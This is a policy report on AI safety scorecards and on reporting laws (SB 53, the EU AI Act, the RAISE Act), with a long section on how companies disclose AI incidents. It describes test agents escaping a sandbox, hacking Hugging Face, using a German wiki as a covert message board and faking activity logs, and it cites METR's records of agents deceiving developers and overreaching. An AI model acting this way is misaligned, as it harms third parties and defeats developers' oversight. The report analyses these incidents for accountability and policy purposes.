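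The reviewers' briefing can also count against Chinese companies. For Risk Assessment, it states that no binding national rule or standard explicitly covers the most severe risks from advanced AI, so the Chinese companies can't rely on the law in this domain. All three got an F.

Reviewers still have to decide how much credit a company deserves for obeying the law. The 2026 report says the three Chinese companies' grades for frameworks and governance largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership. It describes leaving extreme risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

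That criticism is fair if the index is meant to measure a company's initiative. But if it is meant to measure how well the public is protected, a legal duty may be worth more than a voluntary promise, which a company can withdraw. Four Western companies had just weakened their promises to pause. Western companies are also starting to publish safety information because the law requires it, so it would be inconsistent to discount compliance only when the company is Chinese.

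Some Chinese companies do better when graders look beyond company documents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- for Current Harms, which includes outside benchmark results, while Meta got a D- and xAI and Mistral each got an F. DeepSeek, however, did poorly on the benchmarks.

Stanford's graders had a Chinese speaker do an extra round of searching for information on Alibaba and DeepSeek. Wan and colleagues concede that they may still have missed some, and that some indicators may assume a Western relationship between companies and the state. The gap between the countries is still small. Alibaba and DeepSeek averaged 29 points, while the American companies other than IBM averaged 36.5, or 31.4 if Writer is also excluded.

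### Why a score changes

Meta rose from sixth place in the AI Safety Index in Winter 2025 to fourth in Summer 2026, and its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32. We can conclude very little from the change in rank, because xAI and Z.ai, which had been just ahead of Meta, both lost points. Meta would have come fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10.

Meta's score may have risen because the company became more careful, because it disclosed more about what it was already doing, or because the graders changed their criteria. An approaching legal deadline could have prompted either of the first two changes, and improvements that the law brought about are not evidence that scorecards work.

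| Domain | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | What reviewers or staff noted about Meta in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D | D+ | More tests, by Meta and by outsiders |
| Current Harms | D+ | D- | A $375 million jury finding over children's safety |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ | C- | More detail on how models might cause harm |
| Existential Safety | F | F | Some engagement with extreme risks |
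| Governance and Accountability | D | D+ | Reasonable whistleblowing policy, poor record |
| Information Sharing | D- | D+ | First survey response, and a change of attitude after a leadership reshuffle |

Changed criteria are the easiest cause to rule out. The only new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, are in Current Harms, the one domain where Meta's grade fell, so they can't have raised Meta's score and may have held it down. But the panel also changed, and one reviewer who grades more generously could account for some of the smaller gains.

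There is good evidence that disclosure changed. In Winter 2025 the institute advised Meta to complete its survey, and Meta did so for the next edition. Meta's score for Information Sharing rose by between 0.3 and 1.0. Taking part in the survey could have added up to 0.43 if reviewers weighted the indicators equally. Meta also seems to have shared details of its whistleblowing policy through the survey, which may have raised its grade for Governance and Accountability.

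The law probably had some influence on Meta's framework. California's SB 53 took effect between the two editions, and the EU was due to start penalising companies in August 2026. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached.

But only Anthropic and Meta improved, and on average the five grades rose by 0.04 points. If the deadlines alone had produced better frameworks, we would expect all five companies to have improved. The weaker promises to pause may have cancelled out some improvements, so this doesn't prove that the law had no effect, but it suggests that Meta did something the others didn't.

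The remaining possibility is that Meta changed its conduct. The best evidence for this is the extra tests and the bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks. The lower grade for Current Harms doesn't show that Meta became more careless, since that domain had new indicators and a jury finding usually concerns events from years earlier. It's also uncertain whether Meta tested more than before, because it may have run similar tests on earlier models without reporting them. A grader could find out by asking Meta and the outside testers when each test took place.

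## What the law now makes companies report, and to whom

Public authorities can often require AI developers to answer questions that independent graders can only ask, such as when Meta ran a test. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish some safety information and to send some to the state. The European Union and New York also have reporting laws.

Whether these laws could replace the scorecards depends on four questions. Can the public see the information? Can a reader use it to compare companies? Does anyone judge whether the precautions are good enough? And does anyone check that the company is telling the truth?

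### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. According to an analysis that month by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the law applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the demanding duties fall only on large frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

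A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the company's own use of its models. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Before this requirement, anyone comparing versions of Google DeepMind's framework had to guess why some passages had become vaguer.

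When a frontier developer releases a model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can meet these requirements by including the information in a system card.

Companies also use powerful models internally, whether or not they later release them. Large developers must send summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from this use to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.

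The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
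- evaded the control of its developer or user.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
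- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

Companies submit incident reports and internal-use summaries confidentially, through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Cal OES may share them with legislators and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) reported that those copies may omit what companies call trade secrets. From 2027, Cal OES must also give the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated report on the incidents each year.

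A large developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, or makes materially false statements about its compliance, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law also protects employees whose job is to manage these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on what the company has done about them.

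### What legislators removed

In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that outside auditors check every year whether each large developer was following its own safety protocol. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. By September, legislators had dropped the audits and several other provisions to meet opponents' objections. Business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce had said they would oppose the bill unless it was amended.

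| Subject | Earlier 2025 versions | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Summaries sent to Cal OES in confidence |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
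| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

If thieves copied the weights of a model that could help people make biological weapons, the July draft would have required the developer to tell the state within 15 days, even if nobody had been hurt. The enacted law generally requires no report until the theft leads to a death or an injury, when a warning is much less useful.

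The July draft would also have required developers to include in their release reports the results of assessments by contractors, how much access the contractors had, whether they were independent, and any limits on what they could disclose. The enacted law requires only a summary of how far outsiders were involved. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies about some of these details in its survey, but they don't have to answer.

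Audits would have helped verify companies' claims more than assess the quality of their protocols. An auditor would have checked whether a company followed its own protocol, so a company with an undemanding protocol could have passed easily. Someone would still have had to judge the protocol itself, as SaferAI does.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, providers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

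The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model explaining why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable. Meta declined to sign, but it must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Signatories of the safety chapter publish shortened versions of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California, the public can read the full frameworks, apart from redactions.

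The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is much broader than California's definition of a critical safety incident. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and destroyed $5 million worth of equipment without hurting anyone, the developer would probably have to report it in the EU. California would require a report only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. Under the Code, signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15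 for most other serious harm.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, order a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. In California, the same company would face at most $1 million per violation.

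### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report incidents, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, assess the developers and publish an annual report.

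| Law | What companies report | Who receives it | Can the public see it? | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety frameworks and release reports | Everyone | Yes, with redactions | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents and summaries of internal-use risk | Cal OES | No | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Everyone | Yes | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
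| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Frameworks, model reports and serious incidents | AI Office | Shortened frameworks and model reports, in some cases | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| RAISE Act | Safety policies and incidents | Everyone for policies, the new state office for incidents | The policies | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

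Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, which California dropped. Two California bills from 2025 dealt with who would do such checking. As first drafted, SB 813 would let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors.

Congress could override state laws like these, which is known as preemption. It rejected one proposed ban on state AI regulation in 2025. That November, 36 state attorneys general opposed another, which supporters wanted to add to the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). The Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into preemption, and in December President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.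 An executive order cannot repeal a state law, however, and California officials were still applying SB 53 in August 2026.

According to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, Cal OES may recognise federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's, so that companies need not report the same incident twice.

### What the laws leave to private graders

| Question | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | RAISE Act |
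|---|---|---|---|
| Can the public see the information? | Frameworks and release reports | Mostly not | Safety policies |
| Can a reader compare companies? | Only roughly | The AI Office can, the public hardly | Only roughly |
| Does anyone judge the quality? | No | The AI Office | The new state office |
| Does anyone check that it is true? | The Attorney General, if he investigates | The AI Office, which can test models and demand documents | The Attorney General, if she investigates |

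Graders can partly make up for this secrecy by asking companies to publish more themselves. A company that sends California a summary of its internal-use risks could publish a version of it, and a grader could reward companies that do. But graders cannot see the confidential reports, and the anonymised figures from 2027 won't help them rank companies. If Cal OES announced five incident reports, nobody outside government would know whether they came from five companies or one.

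Companies' disclosures are hard to compare even when they are public. SB 53 sets no standard for what companies disclose, so each developer can choose its own capability thresholds. One might strengthen its safeguards when a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and another only when it can help a trained biologist do something new. Both would meet the law's requirement to describe their thresholds. Release dates and supported languages are easy to compare but provide almost no information about safety.

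A company can comply with SB 53 even if its safety framework is poor. The law requires developers to describe how they approach each of ten subjects, so a framework that barely mentioned each one might satisfy it but would score very poorly in SaferAI's ratings. The AI Office can object if a company's precautions are inadequate, but it has no general duty to publish its opinion of each company, so customers and employees who want a published judgement still need a scorecard.

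Graders can do the least about false claims. SB 53 makes companies' documents somewhat more credible by banning developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made reasonably and in good faith. The threat of a penalty brings the AI industry a little closer to the economists' example, in which firms could not lie. But a developer can be penalized only if someone discovers the lie, and a $1 million penalty is just 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Google.

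The laws also omit much of what scorecards cover. SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, so a company can comply without disclosing its energy use, its labour practices or how its chatbot interacts with children.

### Why legislators began with disclosure

SB 53 followed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to put reasonable safeguards in place and undergo outside audits, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Newsom said he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

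The best argument for starting with disclosure is that nobody yet knows which precautions work. A legislature that fixed a standard in 2025 might have chosen the wrong tests, and companies would have spent money passing them while the dangers changed. Regulators can compare published frameworks before they choose an approach, and learn from incident reports what goes wrong. Disclosure is also fairly cheap for companies that already publish frameworks and system cards, and Anthropic supported the bill.

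This argument depends on the state receiving the evidence. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California had passed SB 53 to learn about dangerous incidents, but Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, Mission Local reported.

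The Institute for Law & AI similarly concluded that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident did not apply, and that it was unclear whether the hack met the conditions for the fourth, a model's deception of its developer. In its commentary, the institute calls the threshold exceptionally high for a basic, undemanding duty to report, and adds that governments would presumably want this information before a disaster. This criticism seems right. A high threshold makes sense for banning a model, because a mistaken ban does a lot of harm, but an unnecessary incident report wastes little more than the time spent writing and reading it.

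The hack might well have been reportable under the July 2025 draft, which covered any loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property". Hugging Face had to deal with an attack that lasted about two and a half days. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, thinks Newsom should have accepted the broader bill.

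OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but now wants it strengthened. In August, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its definition of these incidents covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. That would probably include the Hugging Face hack, but it would leave out many other ways a model could escape control. The proposal also wouldn't provide an auditor, so the state would still depend on developers to notice incidents and describe them honestly.

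### The first enforcement

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. The unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws, so SB 53 could still be relevant to the case, but the news coverage describes no claim for penalties under SB 53 itself.

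Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about how well it controlled them. He also alleges that it broke its own internal policies. SB 53 would let him seek penalties from a large developer that doesn't comply with its own published framework, but an internal policy is not necessarily part of that framework.

Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million for a single violation, 400 times as much. The total could still be large, depending on how the court counts violations, but Bonta's other demands may matter more to OpenAI. He also wants the court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California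 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the hack, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. In February, it had denied a watchdog's claim that it had violated SB 53, telling Fortune (2026) it was confident it complied.

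The lawsuit shows that an investigator can learn much more than a reader of published documents can. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No scorecard had counted these incidents, and if nobody died or was injured, SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of them.

Even an investigator with legal powers may not get all the information they request. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, and his office says the company still hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI has so far provided publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages about selected incidents. OpenAI denies being uncooperative, and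 the court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

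## How companies disclose incidents, and who judges those disclosures

If OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, as the complaint alleges, no grader could have known, because a company that hides its incidents looks the same from outside as one that had none. Graders can easily see when a company has no safety framework, and can score it zero.

The economists' argument about silence is also weaker for incidents. In that argument, buyers think worse of a silent firm because they know it could reveal its quality. A company that is silent about incidents may have none to report, so buyers can't be sure it is withholding anything.

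### Why the company that reports more can look worse

Suppose two companies run AI agents for a year. Company A monitors its agents closely and discloses most of what it finds, and company B does neither.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 | 40 |
| Incidents the company notices | 8 | 10 |
| Incidents it discloses | 6 | 2 |
| Share of all incidents that it discloses | 60% | 5% |

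The public sees only the disclosed incidents, so B looks three times as safe as A, although B had four times as many incidents. A grader would need the total in the first row to calculate the share in the last, but even the companies don't know that total.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 of them in its own tests, and companies shared two anonymously. Of the 24 it took from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic probably just writes more about such incidents, so these counts don't show that its agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that Google's never do.

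Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, expect that while reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. A scorecard that simply counted incidents would add to that disadvantage.

### What the AI Safety Index counts

The Future of Life Institute has two indicators on incidents. One of them, Serious Incident Reporting and Government Notifications, is in the Information Sharing domain. It covers a company's promises to tell governments, other developers or the public about dangerous events, and what the company has reported so far. It includes near misses and cases of models scheming against their developers, so it is much broader than California's definition of a critical safety incident.

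Major Safety Incidents and Response, which the institute added to Current Harms in 2026, covers publicly reported cases of serious actual or potential harm and how the company responded. Reviewers received the following evidence on Anthropic and OpenAI, among other things:

| Evidence | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on notifying authorities | Procedures for detecting, classifying and reporting incidents within legal deadlines | None |
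| Public reports on misuse | Three in 2025, plus figures on banned accounts | Nine between February 2024 and February 2026 |
| Sharing with other developers | Agreement through the Frontier Model Forum | The same agreement |
| Harms on record | A spying campaign that used Claude, and an alleged role in a strike on a school in Iran | Alleged roles in two shootings, two fatal poisonings, an overdose and a suicide |
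| Main sources for these harms | Anthropic for the spying, the press for the strike | Prosecutors, lawsuits and the press |

OpenAI told the institute in its survey response that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. California law already required it to report critical safety incidents, but a company still needs a procedure for determining which events qualify and who decides. The institute's staff found no information on whether xAI or Mistral notify authorities.

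A shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada shows why such a policy matters. Twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the police. OpenAI banned the account but reportedly rejected the recommendation. Eight months later the attacker killed eight people. OpenAI first said the account had not shown a credible or imminent plan, which was its threshold for telling the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised, and the company promised to refer cases to the police more readily.

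OpenAI's nine misuse reports give a grader little evidence of whether the company would disclose a failure of its own. They describe what criminals and foreign governments did with its models and how it caught them. It is much easier for a company to publish reports of misuse it caught than reports of its own mistakes. The reports are still useful to people who defend against hackers and propaganda.

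Anthropic's report on the spying campaign has the same advantage. The company said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about thirty targets, and that it had banned the accounts, warned victims and worked with the authorities. Critics wanted more technical detail so they could check the claims.

Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied involvement in the school strike. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the system had been used. If that is true, the company could not have given a full account, because its customer knew more than it did.

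The evidence on sharing information with other developers doesn't distinguish between the leading companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all parties to the same agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that members had shared such information, but it didn't say which members had done so or what they had shared.

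The second indicator is also hard to compare across companies. OpenAI has a longer list of alleged harms than Anthropic, but its chatbot has a huge public audience, and the index does not adjust for the number of users. Mistral's entry is about hackers who stole its source code, which is a security failure but not a harm caused by its models. The sheet appears to list survey answers about emergency drills and a 24-hour duty roster under Alibaba Cloud, which never returned the survey. The answers probably belong to Z.ai, which did.

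Neither indicator can change a grade much. If reviewers weighted the indicators in each domain equally, a company that went from an F to an A+ on both would gain

4.3 / (10 × 6) + 4.3 / (9 × 6) = 0.07 + 0.08 = 0.15

points overall, about half the distance between a C and a C+.

### Records that don't grade companies

Several projects collect incidents without scoring anyone. The best known is the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about harms involving AI. The OECD's AI Incident Monitor and the AIAAIC Repository do similar work. These archives avoid some of the bias in companies' own accounts because outsiders can also report incidents, but they can't include a failed test that only the developer's staff saw.

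Researchers at MIT built a tracker that uses a language model to classify incidents in the AI Incident Database by type of risk, cause, severity and other features, because there are too many reports for people to classify by hand. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small trial of how well this works. Two human reviewers read the same reports on ten incidents and rated the severity of ten types of harm in each incident. The researchers then compared the reviewers' ratings with each other and with those of eight language models.

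They measured agreement on severity with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Each disagreement counts by the square of its size, so a pair of ratings of 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as a pair of 2 and 3. The two reviewers' score was 0.31, usually labeled "fair", which means that their weighted disagreement was 69% of what we would expect from chance.

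Several models agreed with the reviewers' final verdict on severity at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. But four of the eight models did worse than chance on the risk levels in the EU AI Act. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human standard on all five classifications. They had tuned the instructions on the same ten incidents, so the model may do worse on new ones.

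The low human score matters more for scorecards. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that the score was low partly because the reports were incomplete, the reviewers differed in experience, and the ratings require judgement. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index face the same difficulties and must also judge how well the company responded.

METR also grades the severity of each incident on its list, scoring it for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. An Anthropic model then places the incidents within their tiers, even though most of the public cases come from Anthropic. METR says public accounts often contain very little information, which makes incidents harder to grade and interpret.

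METR found that none of the agents on the list effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But if an agent had erased the evidence, its developer would probably have had nothing to report, and the incident would not be on the list. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not disclose or notice. In August, METR found in its investigation of the Hugging Face hack that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local.

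### How long the public waited in 2026

In 2026, agents from at least three developers accessed outside systems without permission. OpenAI's August technical report on the Hugging Face hack dates the attack to 11–13 July. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July three breaches that happened during evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) made the hijacking public on 4 September.

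| Developer | What happened | Event | First disclosure | Who disclosed it first | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents used a German wiki as a message board | From May | 4 September | Outside researchers, through Reuters | 3 to 4 months from the start |
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | 3 days from the end |
| OpenAI | An unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub | No date reported | 20 July | OpenAI | Unknown |
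| Anthropic | Claude models breached three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Meta | AI systems gained access to outside organisations | No date reported | By 9 September | Meta | Unknown |

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports the GitHub incident, and Mission Local reports the Meta incidents. Neither article gives the incidents' dates.

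Hugging Face, rather than OpenAI, deserves credit for the three-day disclosure, because Hugging Face was the victim and detected, stopped and announced the attack itself. On 21 July, eight days after the attack ended, OpenAI said its agents were responsible. That was well within California's 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to the state.

A long lag can mean that the company noticed late or noticed and kept quiet. The German incident probably involved some of both. OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks before it became public, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. Some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to investigate this kind of activity more widely, but others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation and says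 it has disclosed relevant incidents.

Ranking companies by lag would be unwise because a company that searches its old logs and discloses what it finds will have longer lags than one that never looks. Graders would do better to ask when the company discovered each incident as well as when it happened.

The evidence for the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index closed on 3 June, so none of these disclosures affected its grades. OpenAI's agents were already active in May on German wiki pages that anyone could read, but two researchers didn't find the agents' edits, which numbered more than 15,000, until late August.

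In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed models escaping containment. It warned that other developers could have had similar incidents without disclosing them. By 9 September, Meta had disclosed incidents too.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face hack?

Only one of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident, a model deceiving its developer, might cover the hack. New York and Illinois share that definition. Arnold and Llerena examine its three conditions and conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

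The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, there was no public information on whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The agents may have just used every available means to solve their task. METR later found faked activity logs, which make that explanation much less plausible, so this condition was probably met.

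The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running seems too broad. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, and it had confined them to an isolated environment. Nothing suggests that it designed the test to see whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena also think this condition was arguably met.

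The hardest condition is that the incident must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that the hack did limited financial damage and hurt nobody, so it falls far short of the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage described in the law. There is also a case that the hack qualifies, because the condition concerns risk, and the law lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one way a catastrophe could happen. An agent that breaks into one company without instructions might one day break into a power grid. But someone would have to show that the hack made such a disaster materially more likely than people already thought, and the statute doesn't specify how to show that.

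The state's emergency office has taken the narrower view. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". No court has ruled on the question. After METR's findings, OpenAI's case for not reporting depends almost entirely on the third condition.

Arnold and Llerena test only the state laws, so a reporting duty may have applied elsewhere. The EU's definition of a serious incident doesn't require deception or injury, so the hack might qualify if it seriously harmed property or exposed personal data in breach of EU law. In July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

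Arnold and Llerena's best objection is that a developer often has to investigate an incident before it knows whether SB 53 requires a report. The law requires one only if a model deceived the developer and the risk has grown. Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable even without harm, along with anything unexpected that would change the government's view of the risks. They would also let regulators adjust the rules as they learn.

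Broader definitions would produce more reports, but those reports might still contain very little information. Arnold and Llerena say existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, so they want agencies to have the power to investigate. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues likewise say California will have to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

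At a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the existing rule, SB 53.

### Who checks a company's account

After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI let in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far its security failed, or how effectively it responded, Mission Local reports.

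The most detailed outside account of the hack leaves out OpenAI's response, which the AI Safety Index is supposed to grade. OpenAI deserves some credit for giving the investigators access, since it could have refused. But a grader who credits a company for inviting outside investigators should also consider what the company allowed them to ask.

No scorecard devoted to incident disclosure seems to exist. The Future of Life Institute lists none among the related projects in its 2026 report, and the databases listed by MIT's researchers record incidents but do not grade companies. SaferAI scores what companies promise to do about incidents, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers incidents as one of many topics.

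Such a scorecard could start from the twelve or so questions that Arnold and Llerena think an incident report should answer. These include how the company detected the breach, how soon it warned the people affected, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and whether any harm is continuing. A grader could turn the questions into yes-or-no indicators and apply them to every incident that becomes public. A company that explained six incidents well would then score higher than one that explained two vaguely.

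This would reward fuller accounts of known incidents but do nothing about those a company keeps secret. To encourage companies to admit secret incidents, Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let them report to the government in anonymised, combined form. Legislators would learn more about what goes wrong, but graders still could not tell which company each incident happened at.

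## What happened to the scorecards after reporting became mandatory

Since reporting became mandatory, two of the main scorecards have clearly continued, two have stopped, and a new one has appeared. The table sorts their editions by three dates: August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began; January 2026, when SB 53 took effect; and August 2026, when the European Commission gained its enforcement powers.

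| Scorecard | Before August 2025 | August to December 2025 | January to July 2026 | Since August 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | December 2024, July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | None by 2 December | Continued |
| SaferAI's framework ratings | 2024, July 2025 | December 2025 | Revised study in March, ratings in July | None known | Continued |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | October 2023, May 2024 | December 2025 | None known | None known | Unclear |
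| Wang and colleagues, White House commitments | One study, with evidence up to the end of 2024 | – | None known | None known | Unclear |
| AI Lab Watch | 2024, May 2025 | Last update 15 September | None | None known | Lapsed |
| AI Safety Claims | 2025 | Last update 1 September | None | None known | Lapsed |
| Guidelight | – | – | – | August 2026 | New |

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Bommasani and colleagues, is the hardest to classify. Its website features the December 2025 edition, with no mention of a successor. But the team let 19 months pass between its second and third editions, so a year without a new one doesn't mean it has ended the project. Wang and colleagues wrote a single study of old promises and may never have planned a second.

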